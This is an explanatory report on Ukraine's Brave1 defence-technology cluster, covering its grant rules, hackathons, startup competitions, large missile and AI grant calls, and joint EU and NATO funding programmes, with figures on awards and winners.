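# Brave1 hackathons, challenges and grant competitions for AI-enabled defence technology

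## What is Brave1, and how do its competitions work?

Brave1 is the Ukrainian government's defence innovation cluster. It offers private developers of military technology money, testing and a way to get their products to the armed forces. It started in April 2023, fourteen months into Russia's full-scale invasion. The developers make drones, jamming equipment, radars, missiles and software that lets a drone follow a target without a pilot steering it. They had registered more than 3,600 products with the cluster by June 2026, according to *Ukraine's new grant list reads like map of war* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Brave1 does much of its work through competitions, in which officials and soldiers describe a military problem, companies apply with products, and reviewers pick the ones that get money.

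The Ministry of Defence and the Ministry of Digital Transformation launch the large competitions together, and Mykhailo Fedorov has headed both ministries. He was still digital minister at the end of 2025, when he and the EU ambassador opened a joint grant programme that the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, announced in *EU4UA Defence Tech* (2025). Denys Shmyhal was defence minister before Fedorov, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 grant program*, the autumn 2025 call to missile and explosives makers, names him as minister. By July 2026 Fedorov was speaking for Brave1's programmes as defence minister. Yevhen Khmara replaced him on 19 August 2026, after more than a month with nobody in charge of the ministry, according to KP.UA's *Рада призначила Хмару міністром оборони замість Федорова* (2026). Oksana Ferchuk now runs the digital ministry.

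On 19 October 2026 Brave1 announced that Andrii Hrytseniuk, its chief executive during the large competitions of 2025 and 2026, was leaving. LB.ua's *Андрій Гриценюк йде з посади СЕО Brave1* (2026) reported that his successor was not yet known. Iryna Zabolotna remains chief operating officer, and Viktor Rudenko remains acting head of the Innovation Development Fund, the state fund that pays the standard grants. A supervisory board votes on the awards. In August 2026 Liubov Shypovych, co-founder of the charity Dignitas, became deputy head of Brave1's board. Her job is to coordinate developers, the state, volunteers and the military (LB.ua, *Заступницею голови наглядової ради Brave1 стала співзасновниця БФ Dignitas Любов Шипович*, 2026).

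### Hackathons, grants, competitions and trials

Hackathons are the quickest format, giving teams a few days or weeks to build or pitch a solution to a set problem. BraveTech EU, a joint programme with the European Union, runs similar on-site contests called "technology challenges", in which selected startups compete for grants of €120,000 and possible further funding of up to €750,000. Entrants need a product at technology readiness level (TRL) 4 or above, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Grants of up to €120,000*. The scale runs from 1, a basic idea, to 9, a product proven in use. Brave1 also holds an annual startup competition called Battle Proven. Selection partners for the 2026 edition included the Unmanned Systems Forces and two army and National Guard corps, according to Odessa Journal's *Brave1 launches “Battle Proven 2026” defense startup competition* (2026).

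Standing grants are Brave1's routine form of funding. A company can apply when it has a product ready, without waiting for a themed call, though Brave1 has paused the programme at least once. The grants are small by defence standards. Applicants must first pass the defence assessment, Brave1's expert review of a product's military usefulness and readiness.

A Brave1 "grant competition" has a deadline, a stated theme and usually far more money. The organisers want products that are ready for the front and meet a set technical specification. Funding for one project can reach hundreds of millions of hryvnias (UAH).

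In a comparative field trial, manufacturers bring working products to a range and the organisers measure how they perform on the same tasks. A trial can stand alone or be one stage of a grant programme. UNITE – Brave NATO, a joint programme with NATO, sends every selected product through a testing platform called TEST in UKRAINE (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *UNITE*, 2026).

### From a military need to a published call

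Brave1 works with the armed forces to draw up the list of priorities that determines what its standing grants will support. In the latest revision, at the start of July 2026, Brave1 and the Defence Forces identified 53 technology priorities in nine areas, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's announcement, *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*. Hrytseniuk explained that the battlefield keeps changing and the grants have to keep up with it, dev.ua reported in *Almost 1 billion UAH for explosives production and new grant priorities*.

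The entries range from fairly specific items, such as hyperspectral cameras, which record many narrow bands of light, to whole industries, such as autonomous drones. The list also includes swarms, navigation, underwater drones, laser weapons, and electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving radio signals) against glide bombs. A parallel list of more than 40 priorities, under a special BraveTech EU grant, includes exoskeletons, evacuation drones, hand-launched interceptors, and automatic guidance modules, add-ons that use machine vision to steer a weapon to a target already acquired.

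A company cannot design to a heading like that, so the themed calls add detail. For example, the first round of the EU-funded programme of late 2025 asked for new radar systems and for interceptor drones (which destroy other drones in flight) that could exceed 450 km/h. UNN (2025) reported that products had to be at TRL 5 or 6, that applications were open from 1 December to 14 January, and that grants of up to €150,000 would cover validation, a prototype and tests. The third round, in July 2026, covered individual parts (propellers, dense battery packs, power electronics and frames) and offered 20 teams up to €33,000 each. Entrants had to start at TRL 3 or 4 and advance at least one level, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 запустив новий етап грантової програми на розробку компонентів для безпілотників* (2026). Reviewers can check afterwards whether a product has met a speed threshold or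 moved up a readiness level.

Organisers tend to disclose less about larger competitions. *Up to UAH 100 million for breakthrough AI solutions*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, lists four public themes for a competition worth up to that amount: autonomous drones, guidance and thermal targeting for interceptors, AI for stopping guided bombs, and simulators for training and testing autonomous systems. For the November 2026 competitions, the ministries went further and kept the detailed terms confidential. The public learned that detection range and altitude would matter for radars and production cost for jet engines, but was given no figures. A company sees the rest only after passing a background check and signing a non-disclosure agreement, as Компьютерное Обозрение reported in *Міноборони, Мінцифри та Brave1 запускають грантові конкурси на розробку керованих ракет*. The secrecy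 is understandable in wartime, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the winning products with what the state asked for.

### The grant rules of May 2024

The fullest public account of how Brave1 makes its selections is *Положення про Грантову програму Brave1 (нова редакція)* (2024), a nine-page set of rules for the standing grants published by the Innovation Development Fund (Фонд розвитку інновацій) and dated 10 May 2024. The rules describe the whole process from scoring to contract, but they are best read as a historical record because Brave1 has since changed the grant amounts.

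Private companies registered in Ukraine could apply, and so could Ukrainian citizens who promised to register a business before signing. State and municipal enterprises could not apply, nor could companies with Russian or Belarusian owners, tax debts, open bankruptcy cases or corruption offences.

The size of the grant depended on two scores the product had already received in the defence assessment: the overall score (Q) and a rating of its current readiness (R3).

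| Overall score (Q) | Readiness score (R3) | Largest possible grant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 4 or more | UAH 500,000 |
| 4 or more | 5 or more | UAH 1 million |
| 5 or more | 5 or more | UAH 2 million |

At the rate of UAH 40 to the dollar implied elsewhere in the rules, those ceilings came to $12,500, $25,000 and $50,000. To qualify for a higher ceiling, a product had to meet the threshold on both scores, so one with a Q of 6 but an R3 of only 4 stayed at UAH 500,000.

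After receiving its scores, the company applied on the fund's website. It attached a budget covering one to six months and a set of goals for the funding, with dates for reaching them. Fund staff then checked the application for compliance, normally within two working days. They could return a faulty application, and the applicant had five working days to correct it. If it was still faulty after three returns, the fund could reject it.

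Three experts then scored each application. The fund did not tell applicants who the experts were, and applicants could not contact them or the board at any stage. Each expert gave up to 5 points for the grant's likely effect on the product and up to 5 for how achievable the goals were. The fund averaged the three totals and rejected any application that scored below 6 out of 10. The defence assessment had already considered whether the army needed the product, so the experts judged whether this sum, spent on this plan, would move it forward.

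A product with a Q of 4 and an R3 of 5 can receive at most UAH 1 million. If the three experts award it 7, 6 and 5 points, the average is 6.0 and the application goes to the supervisory board. If the second expert gives 5 instead of 6, the average drops to 5.67 and the application fails.

An application that passed was only recommended for funding. The board received the application, the compliance report and the expert scores, and a majority of its full membership had to approve the grant. The rules set no deadline for that vote. A successful applicant then had 20 working days to supply documents, including proof of a separate bank account for the grant, and the parties normally signed within three working days after that.

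The grant could pay for wages, materials, equipment, research, testing and transport. Wages could take up no more than half of the budget, and transport and foreign customs charges no more than a fifth, unless the experts accepted a case for exceeding those shares. Wages were also limited to UAH 120,000 per post. The fund would not pay for weapons, live ammunition, marketing, travel, recruitment, old debts or anything in cash, and it would pay rent only for test sites.

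The fund described its grants as non-repayable but kept the right to reclaim all or part of the money. It could do so if information was false or incomplete, if the rules were breached, or if the supervisory board decided to, for which no further reason was specified.

Other limits stopped a few companies from taking most of the funding. An applicant could receive at most UAH 30 million in a calendar year, and could not apply again while the spending reports for five earlier grants awaited final approval. A company that had received one of the two smaller grants could apply once more with the same product, for up to UAH 1 million, if the fund had approved its reports and the improved version received a Q of at least 6 in a new defence assessment.

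### What has changed since

Grants grew first. When Brave1 reopened the programme after a break, under its then head Natalia Kushnerska, it offered grants of UAH 500,000, 1 million, 2 million, 4 million or 8 million. The amount still depended on the assessment score, with 4 points qualifying for the smallest grant and 7 for the largest, as Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence news site, reported in *From UAH 500 thousand to 8 million*.

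The July 2026 revision kept the range but tied the sum to TRL, so a more mature product can receive more money. The range is about $11,000 to $179,000 at the 19 August 2026 exchange rate of UAH 44.78 to the dollar, as given in the page header of УНН's *Рада назначила Евгения Хмару министром обороны Украины* (2026). The special BraveTech EU grant offers up to UAH 8 million at any TRL, and recipients are expected to produce a working prototype. Foreign companies were previously excluded, but a government resolution now allows Brave1 to finance startups from other countries.

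Fedorov described the €150,000 ceiling of the EU-funded round as twice the standard Brave1 grant. At the August exchange rate, that is roughly UAH 7.8 million, almost the same as the top standard grant. Either the top tier was closed at the time or he was comparing it with a more typical award.

Hrytseniuk outlined a different procedure for Brave1's large competitions in an interview reported in Militarnyi's *Eight Companies Secure Brave1 Funding for Ballistic and Air Defense Missile Development*. A military commission reads all the applications, and the teams pitch their projects. Independent experts then make their own evaluation, and the supervisory board makes the final decision after studying the projects and both sets of results. Officers therefore judge the rival proposals directly, whereas under the 2024 rules military usefulness was decided before anyone applied for money. Brave1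 usually pays in tranches as the developer reaches agreed milestones, so a project that stalls early should cost the state only part of the award. Brave1 also conducts technical reviews during the work and can introduce a company to component suppliers or to institutes with the right laboratory.

The sums have risen quickly. Межа reported in *Brave1 launches grant competitions to develop the production of explosives* that Brave1 opened four competitions in September 2025 with project budgets of UAH 100 to 150 million. The November 2026 calls allow up to UAH 75 million ($1.7 million) for an air-to-air missile, UAH 100 million ($2.2 million) for a radar and UAH 350 million ($7.8 million) for a turbojet engine.

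The Ministry of Defence's July announcements differed on the scale of the funding. Its notice on the new grants gave "more than UAH 100 million" as the total for the coming competitions, while the ministry's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab* gave it as the amount available per project. The November ceilings fit the per-project figure much better.

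Companies now file for these competitions through Prozorro, the state procurement system, which Brave1 had not used for its own grant competitions before. Applications for the missile and radar calls closed on 5 November, three days after Компьютерное Обозрение published the news. The ministries had told manufacturers at a closed meeting, so some had more warning than the public. The short deadline may also matter less if the first filing only gives a company access to the confidential terms. UNITE – Brave NATO works this way, with a compliance review first and full proposals later.

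### How much Brave1 has paid out

By May 2024 the programme had made 189 grants worth $3.3 million, or about $17,000 each. By July 2026 it had made nearly 1,000 grants worth more than UAH 5.8 billion (about $130 million at the August rate), according to the Ministry of Defence. The average grant was therefore about UAH 5.8 million, or $130,000. Standing grants alone are unlikely to explain this average, because they start at UAH 500,000 and were capped at UAH 2 million under the 2024 rules. A fairly small number of large awards probably accounts for much of the total. In the explosives competition, whose results the ministry announced alongside these figures, the state committed UAH 620 million to six companies.

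Euromaidan Press put the grants at only $50 million as of June 2026. That figure is probably out of date, because it almost exactly matches the converted value of Kushnerska's earlier total, UAH 2.2 billion for a little over 500 grants.

Ferchuk said in November that Brave1 had issued almost 300 grants in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and that the 2027 budget sets aside 36% more for defence technology through Brave1 than the year before.

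## What did the hackathons and short challenges ask for, and who won?

### Anti-Shahed, June 2023

The richest of these contests was probably not run by Brave1. In June 2023, when Brave1 was two months old, the Ministry of Digital Transformation invited Ukrainian teams to a weekend hackathon on stopping the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia had been launching at Ukraine since the previous autumn. TechUkraine's *Results of the Drone Hackathon “Anti-Shahed”* (2023) credits the event to the General Staff, the digital ministry and the infrastructure ministry, as part of Army of Drones, a government project that supplied drones to the front. It does not list Brave1 among the organisers. The two projects are easy to confuse because the digital ministry was behind both Brave1 and Army of Drones.

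The Kyiv Independent reported that the ministry wanted people with an idea to develop, people with an anti-drone product to show, and makers of battle-ready drones. More than 200 developers, engineers and other specialists took part, according to Economichna Pravda's *3 Ukrainian firms to receive US$1 million each to develop anti-drone projects* (2023). They formed 50 teams and had two days to present their projects to the security and defence forces. Two days is hardly enough to build something that can bring down a Shahed, so the judges must have relied largely on work the teams had done beforehand.

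The prize was a $1 million contract, provided that the product proved effective and the Defence Forces confirmed that they needed it right away, according to UADN's *Ukraine to offer $1 million reward at anti-drone hackathon*. The judges picked three winners, though early reports had mentioned one, and the government promised each winner $1 million for manufacturing and scaling up, according to Zehrung (2023) in *Ukraine awards $3 million in funding to tech developers*. Brave1's whole grant programme paid out only slightly more than $3 million in its first year or so.

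The ministry's announcement, as published by TechUkraine, does not name the three companies, so outsiders cannot match the $3 million to any product. The money had only been promised, because the companies had not yet signed contracts.

### Precision, July 2024

Brave1 organised Precision, a four-day hackathon on helping troops hit their targets more accurately and with fewer losses. When Brave1 opened the call in May, AIN (2024) listed topics including targeting algorithms and machine-learning models, software that combines data from several sensors into one picture of a target, munitions that correct their course in flight, and virtual-reality simulators for training soldiers. Teams could also work on autonomous systems and on networks linking forces in the field. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Hosts Precision Hackathon to Find New Solutions to Defeat Enemy* gives no performance figure for any of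 these topics, so the teams seem to have had a lot of freedom to choose which problem to solve.

The first day was a conference. A General Staff representative and serving soldiers described what the forces needed, and procurement officials said that technology had become one of their priorities. More than 60 teams then worked for two days with mentors, including officers and scientists. Of these teams, 48 presented to a jury that included military, government, business and charity representatives. The jury chose 12 finalists, and each received a cash prize to develop its project further.

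More than 400 developers attended the event, and teams with advanced prototypes could test them at a testing ground on the fourth day. Militarnyi describes this testing after the jury's decision, so the prizes were apparently based on presentations and expert opinion rather than measured results. The names of the 12 teams and the size of the prizes do not seem to be public, and outsiders cannot trace any winning project from the event to the front.

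### Machine Offensive

The Ministry of Defence ran its own hackathon series, which appears in English-language reports as "Machine Offensive", "Machine Assault" or "Onslaught of Machines". According to UNN, Brave1 co-organised the first one with the General Staff and the Ministry of Strategic Industries.

At the first drone hackathon, which aimed to improve drones, twelve teams won $10,000 each. Opanasenko's *The Ministry of Defense announced the winners of the first drone hackathon* lists the areas they worked in: algorithms that recognise and lock on to targets, navigation systems, secure communications and fast real-time data transmission. Afterwards the ministry held weekly online meetings, open to all participants including those who had not won, where soldiers told developers how new equipment was performing on the battlefield. For engineers with no army contacts, this regular access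 to users may well have been more valuable than the prize.

Machine Offensive 2.0 had a much narrower brief. Teams had to work on guided bombs, which existing air defences struggle to intercept, or on drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which are hard to jam because they need no radio link. More than 50 teams from Ukraine and abroad took part, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Defence has announced the winners*. They worked online with mentors from the armed forces for three weeks, far longer than at the other hackathons, and then presented to judges in person. Odessa Journal dates the final to 7 and 8 December. The year was most likely 2024, when those dates fell on a weekend.

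Twelve teams again won, sharing $150,000 from the event's partners, an average of $12,500 each. Both problems were hard to solve in three weeks with so little money. Electronic warfare against glide bombs was still on Brave1's priority list in July 2026, so whatever the winners produced did not fully solve that problem.

### The Jammer Hackathon, December 2024

The Jammer Hackathon, which Brave1 held with the investment fund D3, is the best documented of the hackathons and had the most concrete problem. The organisers asked teams to disrupt the commercial drones that Russian forces used most, and Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Developers Compete in Hackathon to Create Anti-Drone Technologies* names two models, the DJI Mavic 3 and the Autel 4T. The teams were to look for weaknesses in the drones' control protocols and components.

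They could also work on automatically detecting commercial drones whose operators had hidden their identity, as well as first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot flies by watching video from the onboard camera. This group of tasks also included direction finding and automatic tracking.

More than 70 people in over 25 teams worked for three days. Five projects won money:

| Team | Project | Prize |
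|---|---|---|
| Not named | Suppressing control signals and video transmission | $20,000 |
| Himera | FORT, a "reactive" electronic-warfare system | $10,000 |
| Pugach | Detecting and spoofing video from FPV drones | $7,000 |
| Phantom Defense | Algorithm for detecting and suppressing control and video channels | $7,000 |
| SPRMT | Support for radio monitoring, direction finding and countermeasures | $7,000 |

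The prizes add up to $51,000. Brave1 and D3 offered another $50,000 to the teams that made the best progress over the following month. A three-day contest rewards a convincing demonstration, and some teams stop work once they have their prize, so the additional money gave them a reason to continue. Militarnyi published its report too early to say who earned it.

The Kyiv Polytechnic Institute announced that Phantom Defense, a team of four of its electronics students, had taken third place. Two other teams also received $7,000, so the three teams presumably shared third place. Students also had their own contest, the "Drone with Paws" challenge, which 33 teams entered.

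Any winner hoping to sell a jammer faced competition from more than 50 Ukrainian manufacturers, which were already developing over 100 electronic-warfare and electronic-intelligence systems, according to Militarnyi. A team with a working algorithm still had to build it into equipment that soldiers could carry, then get that equipment through codification, the official registration that allows the armed forces to adopt and buy a product.

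### Battle Proven

Battle Proven is for companies that are further along. Brave1 runs it at Defense Tech Valley, its annual trade event in Lviv, and finalists pitch on stage. On 16 and 17 September 2025, 30 Ukrainian startups competed for $60,000 in prizes before a jury of investors, soldiers and people from larger defence companies. The money came from the drone makers Tekever, Quantum Systems and Athlon Avia, the investor NUNC Capital and the accelerator Defence Builder, according to *Brave1 Defense Tech Valley 2025 in Lviv draws 5,000 visitors*.

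The three category winners all used AI to interpret images or to fly drones. Odessa Journal's *Top Ukrainian defense startups triumph at Tech Valley 2025* describes their products:

- **Clarity** (Trail Blazers category) makes software that searches aerial images for enemy equipment and positions. Work that took an analyst about six hours takes 20 minutes with the software.
- **Dwarf Engineering** (Gamechangers) makes Narsil, an add-on that lets a drone keep flying when it loses its radio link or satellite navigation. The operator gives it commands and does not have to hold a joystick throughout, which shortens training.
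- **Farsight Vision** (Power Players) turns images and sensor data from drones into 3D models for planning missions, spotting threats and navigating without GPS. It had more than 3,200 users.

A fourth company, Blue Bird, won a special award from Tekever for its drone detection and jamming equipment.

The figures come from an awards announcement that doesn't describe how they were measured. The six-hour comparison, for example, depends heavily on how many images the analyst had to check and how many targets the software missed. The announcement is better evidence of use than of performance, since Ukrainian forces already had Clarity's software and five units had adopted Narsil within two months of its release.

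All of this happened before the award, so Battle Proven did not cause it. The jury was picking companies that soldiers had already chosen. That makes the winners less risky than those of a three-day hackathon, but we can learn little from their success about what the competition adds.

Dwarf Engineering won again eleven days later at IT Arena, a technology conference also held in Lviv. Scroll.media's *11 Startups Secure Over $2.8M at IT Arena 2025* lists it among three defence winners. The second prize confirms that juries liked the product, but it is weaker evidence than an army order would be.

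Brave1 gave soldiers a larger part in the judging for 2026. Its three military selection partners were to help choose the 30 finalists and evaluate them on stage, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Battle Proven 2026*. The entry rules favoured products that were already in use at the front or likely to be within a year. The Trail Blazers category was for concepts, Game Changers for products that had been field-tested, and Power Players for products that troops used systematically and were ready for larger production.

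The contest ran in 2025 with only Ukrainian startups pitching, and the 2026 edition was open to foreign ones, although Khomenko called the contest new in *Ukraine Opens Battlefield-Tested Startup Competition to Global Defense Firms*. Applications closed on 15 June, and the final was scheduled for 16 and 17 September. The winners do not seem to have received much publicity, if Brave1 has announced them at all.

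### What a prize could pay for

Other funders' offers give a rough idea of what development costs. The table converts hryvnias to dollars at the August 2026 rate and euros at the rate Scroll.media used, about $1.18 per euro.

| Money on offer | Amount per team | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lviv city grant, 2026 | Up to $6,700 | Helping prototype-stage teams reach field tests |
| Jammer Hackathon | $7,000 to $20,000 | Prize |
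| Machine Offensive, first edition | $10,000 | Prize |
| Machine Offensive 2.0 | $12,500 on average | Prize |
| EU-funded component grant, 2026 | Up to $39,000 | Raising a drone part by at least one readiness level |
| Defence Builder accelerator, 2026 | Up to $65,000 | Support for teams in the accelerator |
| EU-funded grant, 2025 | Up to $176,000 | Validation, a prototype and tests |
| Anti-Shahed contract | $1 million | Production and scaling |

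A $10,000 prize is about a quarter of the largest component grant and 6% of the largest EU-funded grant for a prototype and its tests. Many projects will need less than these maximums, but a team building an interceptor or a radar would soon spend the prize. Brave1's 2024 grant rules limit wages to about $3,000 per post. At that limit, the prize would cover three posts and leave $1,000 for parts.

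Small sums go further in software. For four students refining a detection algorithm, $7,000 could plausibly cover radio equipment and recorded signals, though not their time. Lviv's city council evidently considers amounts like this useful. 24 Канал's *До 300 тисяч гривень на військову технологію* reported in November 2026 that the council's competition has a total budget of UAH 650,000, enough for two full grants of UAH 300,000. The competition is open to teams that have at least two defence-technology specialists and are still working on a prototype.

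A hackathon winner with a physical product would therefore need a larger backer fairly soon. One option is an accelerator such as Defence Builder, whose third group of nine teams received up to $65,000 each from the accelerator and the company General Chereshnia (24 Канал's *Рій катерів проти "шахедів" і бомбер на 600 кілометрів*). Another is a standing Brave1 grant. These range from about the value of a hackathon prize to 16 times that.

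Private investors can offer more than most prizes. At IT Arena 2025, 11 startups secured over $2.8 million, an average of about $255,000 each, while the six winners of the startup competition shared $60,000. Funds announced investments of €200,000 in each of four companies, including two of the defence winners, BabAI and Bravo Dynamics. A startup could also raise several times the entire Battle Proven prize fund by meeting the right investor at that month's Defense Tech Valley, which by Hrytseniuk's count drew more than 300 international investors and over 1,000 military personnel.

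## What have the large grant competitions and joint European and NATO calls funded?

In September 2025 Brave1 opened four competitions for projects that need far more money than a hackathon prize, such as developing a missile or a radar. They covered explosives, air defence against drones, a Ukrainian counterpart to HIMARS (the American truck-mounted rocket launcher) and artificial intelligence. Developers had until 9 September to ask for the terms, Межа reported.

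### The AI competition

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine wanted AI that would let drones carry out more of a mission without a pilot. The ministry's four themes were autonomous drones, interceptor guidance, defence against guided bombs, and simulators. A guidance module would take over near the end of an interceptor's flight, when a pilot watching a video feed has the least time to react. Simulators mainly help developers, because their software can fail thousands of times on a computer before anyone risks a real aircraft.

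The competition offered up to UAH 100 million, or about $2.2 million, more likely for each project than for all the winners together. The ministry's wording allows either reading, and dev.ua's *UAH 100 million in grant funding for AI solutions* took the amount as the total. However, Межа gave project budgets of UAH 100 to 150 million for the four competitions, and the six explosives winners later received an average of UAH 103 million each from the state.

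Neither Brave1 nor the ministries appear to have published the AI winners. In a January 2026 dev.ua interview, *We've made a huge leap. But there's still room to jump*, Hrytseniuk listed AI among the large competitions Brave1 had recently held and counted five categories, although the public call had four. The interview doesn't include the number of AI applicants or awards. Brave1 released the number of winners for missiles and explosives, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the missing AI figures. Brave1 may have funded several AI companies or none.

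AI developers could also apply for special grants of up to UAH 8 million for target recognition and guidance, battlefield analysis, navigation without GPS and automated decision-making. More than 200 companies in the cluster were working on AI at the time, and the smaller grants could reach many more of them than a few awards of UAH 100 million.

Brave1's later competitions went well beyond AI. Those announced in July 2026 covered humanoid robots, microwave weapons, radars and drone-launched missiles, according to dev.ua. Winners of the explosives competition were setting up production of TNT and other compounds. None of the July competitions was specifically for AI, although a humanoid robot or a defence against guided bombs would need a lot of it.

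### Cheap missiles for shooting down drones

More is publicly known about the air-defence competition. It was meant to give Ukraine a missile cheap enough to fire in large numbers at drones, including the jet-powered Shahed, which is much faster than the propeller version and harder to shoot down. By late August 2026, Russia was sending small groups of drones at the Kyiv region almost continuously, many of them jet-powered.

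Brave1 capped the cost per launch at $20,000 to $25,000, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 chief details new defences against Russian jet drones*. A jet-powered Shahed costs $100,000 to $150,000, or 4 to 7.5 times as much. In the least favourable case, a $25,000 missile against a $100,000 drone, the defender breaks even if one launch in four succeeds. This calculation excludes the cost of the radar, launcher and crew, as well as the value of whatever the drone would have destroyed. The cap is a condition of the competition, and nobody has published the cost of the finished missiles.

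Eighteen companies applied, all with air-defence projects, and four of them also proposed tactical ballistic missiles. *Ukrainian developers submitted 18 air defense missile systems and 4 tactical ballistic* (dev.ua) gives a total of 22 because Fedorov counted projects rather than companies when he announced the entries in November 2025.

Reports differ on how many companies won funding. Militarnyi counted eight, for ballistic and air-defence missiles together. LB.ua reported that six companies received more than UAH 1 billion in total, but it covered only small air-defence missiles and their launchers, seeker heads and radars. The simplest explanation is that six companies won money for air defence and two others for ballistic missiles. In the January interview, Hrytseniuk also spoke of eight companies, with products ranging from less than 70 centimetres to several metres long, which suggests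 that the group included both types of missile.

Timing could also explain part of the difference. LB.ua's figure covers the second half of 2025, but Brave1 signed its latest contracts in January 2026, so the count of six may leave out some winners.

UAH 1 billion shared among six companies is an average of about UAH 167 million, above Brave1's stated maximum of UAH 150 million. Shared among eight, the average is UAH 125 million, which is within the range. Either Brave1 raised the limit for air defence, some companies won more than one award, or the billion includes ballistic missiles. The averages don't show which explanation is correct.

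The January contracts run for 12 to 18 months, so the developers should finish between January and July 2027. Hrytseniuk told Militarnyi that progress was better than expected but would not say whether any of the missiles were ready for use.

#### The four Banderols

By mid-August 2026 the military had used a system that a Brave1 grant helped create to shoot down four Banderols, Russian jet-powered weapons that LB.ua calls "missile-drones". Hrytseniuk said that each interception cost much less than a Banderol, and that other Ukrainian products could also hit the weapon.

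He did not name the system or the grant behind it, so we can't be sure the air-defence competition funded it. A company that signed in January would have needed to get a new weapon into combat within about seven months, on a contract that allowed at least twelve. An earlier grant fits the dates better. By February 2025, 19 companies had joined a Brave1 missile programme that included air-defence missiles. The system could also be an interceptor drone, which Brave1 funds separately. The four interceptions show that the product works in combat, but we would need the number of attempts to say how well.

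#### Parts and supervision

Some of the delays come from components that Ukraine did not make or that only one supplier made, such as rocket fuel and the seeker heads that find a missile's target. Brave1 has given eight grants of up to UAH 8 million each for rocket fuel.

Brave1 also supervises missile projects more closely than most other projects, with joint meetings every week or two. It has agreements with eight Ukrainian universities and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, so that it can bring in specialists. Hrytseniuk described a developer of heat-seeking equipment who was buying sensors from several countries without knowing the field well. An expert reviewed the list and removed the sensors that would not work, the kind of help that could save a small company months.

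By January 2026 Brave1 had issued more than 800 grants of all sizes and had sued 11 recipients (about 1.4%) for refunds. Hrytseniuk compared this favourably with venture capital, where one success in ten can be enough. But the low number of lawsuits is better evidence that companies kept to the terms than that their products succeeded, and he acknowledged that some recipients had closed or had failed to expand production. Since 2025 banks have checked spending before the money leaves a company's account, which should prevent some disputes.

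### Four approaches to interceptor drones

Interceptor drones are a cheaper alternative to anti-aircraft missiles. Hrytseniuk told dev.ua that one drone is less effective than a missile, but that several together can achieve the same result. Ukrainian forces first used them against reconnaissance drones and later against Shaheds. Dozens of companies now make interceptors.

Jet-powered Shaheds have made speed the main problem. LB.ua lists four approaches that Brave1 is funding:

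- **Turbojet interceptors** use an engine like that of a cruise missile. The engine alone costs $5,000 to $8,000.
- **Impeller interceptors** use an electrically driven fan. The engine costs $500 to $1,000, which Hrytseniuk put at about one-eighth of the price of a turbojet.
- **Racing quadcopters** are electric drones with four rotors that can exceed 450 km/h.
- **Head-on systems** meet the Shahed from the front. Six companies are developing them.

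The saving on an impeller applies only to the engine. The complete interceptor will not be eight times cheaper, because it still needs a body, a camera, a radio and a warhead. But saving several thousand dollars matters a great deal when the user expects to lose the interceptor on every successful flight.

An interceptor that attacks head-on can be slower than its target drone because it does not have to catch up. But the two aircraft approach each other very fast, and a pilot who misses is unlikely to get a second attempt. Automatic guidance could help, and Hrytseniuk thought that neither autonomy nor AI had yet reached its potential in interceptors. Brave1 compared guidance modules in a field trial in September 2026.

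On 29 August 2026 Khmara, the new defence minister, said that Ukraine had four "potential interceptors" able to shoot down jet-powered Shaheds. These are products and may not correspond to the four approaches. He did not link any of them to a particular grant.

### EU4UA Defence Tech

The European Union is funding some of the same work on a smaller scale through EU4UA Defence Tech, which has a budget of €3.3 million for three rounds. Brave1 runs the programme with the Better Regulation Delivery Office (BRDO), a Ukrainian policy organisation.

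Twelve Ukrainian companies won the first round and could each receive up to €150,000 for high-speed interceptors or radars, according to Militarnyi's *Interceptors & Radar Systems*. The article does not name the companies or give the split between interceptors and radars. It describes the interceptors as reaching "up to 450 km/h", but UNN had reported that they had to exceed that speed. A minimum makes more sense because the competition was meant to produce faster interceptors, and it matches Brave1's description of its racing quadcopters.

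Officials from the EU's defence innovation office in Kyiv sat on the selection committee with Brave1, BRDO, the Ministry of Defence and the General Staff, according to the EEAS. The grants can pay for prototypes, tests and intellectual property protection. The winners had six months to refine and test their products. Militarnyi reported the awards no earlier than March 2026, so the work would have ended in September at the earliest. No test results seem to be public.

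If all 12 companies receive the maximum, the first round will cost €1.8 million, more than half the budget. The third round, for drone components, could cost another €660,000. That leaves at most €840,000 for the second round and any other costs.

Applications for the third round closed on 21 August 2026, InternetUA reported, and the whole project ends in February 2027. Even if Brave1 chose teams immediately, they would have less than six months to raise a component by one readiness level. That seems long enough for a propeller or a frame, but power electronics may take longer.

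### UNITE – Brave NATO

Ukraine and NATO announced UNITE – Brave NATO on 25 November 2025. It was their first joint programme for developing tested prototypes further and making them work with allied equipment, according to NATO (2025). Each entry must pair a Ukrainian company with one from a NATO country.

The first competition has a budget of €10 million. Each company can receive €250,000 or €500,000, so a pair gets at most €1 million and the budget would cover 10 to 20 pairs. NATO and Ukraine each provide half, according to NCIA (2026), the NATO communications agency that runs the contracts. NATO pays the allied companies from its assistance package for Ukraine, and the Ukrainian digital ministry pays the Ukrainian ones.

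NATO's half of the funding can only go to non-lethal work, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Brave1, NATO Launch €10M Competition for Counter-Drone Technology*. A radar or a jammer fits easily, but a project to build an interceptor that destroys its target might need the Ukrainian partner to handle the lethal part.

Companies find partners through a matching service on Brave1's portal. After a background check, Ukrainian companies can browse foreign ones and vice versa. If two companies express interest in each other, they receive each other's contact details, according to EDR Magazine's *Brave1 and NATO launch first round of UNITE program*. UNITE is for products at TRL 7 or above, meaning that a working prototype already exists. The EU programmes accept much less mature products, so UNITE's should need less development before soldiers can test them.

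The themes changed before applications opened. The original list in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and NATO launch UNITE — BRAVE NATO* included autonomous guidance, the topic closest to AI. By the end of July, Компьютерное Обозрение listed five themes without it: active protection against FPV drones, low-cost defences against Shaheds, signals intelligence, electronic attack on FPV drones, and high-altitude platforms. Neither list comes with an explanation. The organisers may have dropped guidance partly because of the limit on lethal aid, or they may have moved it to another call.

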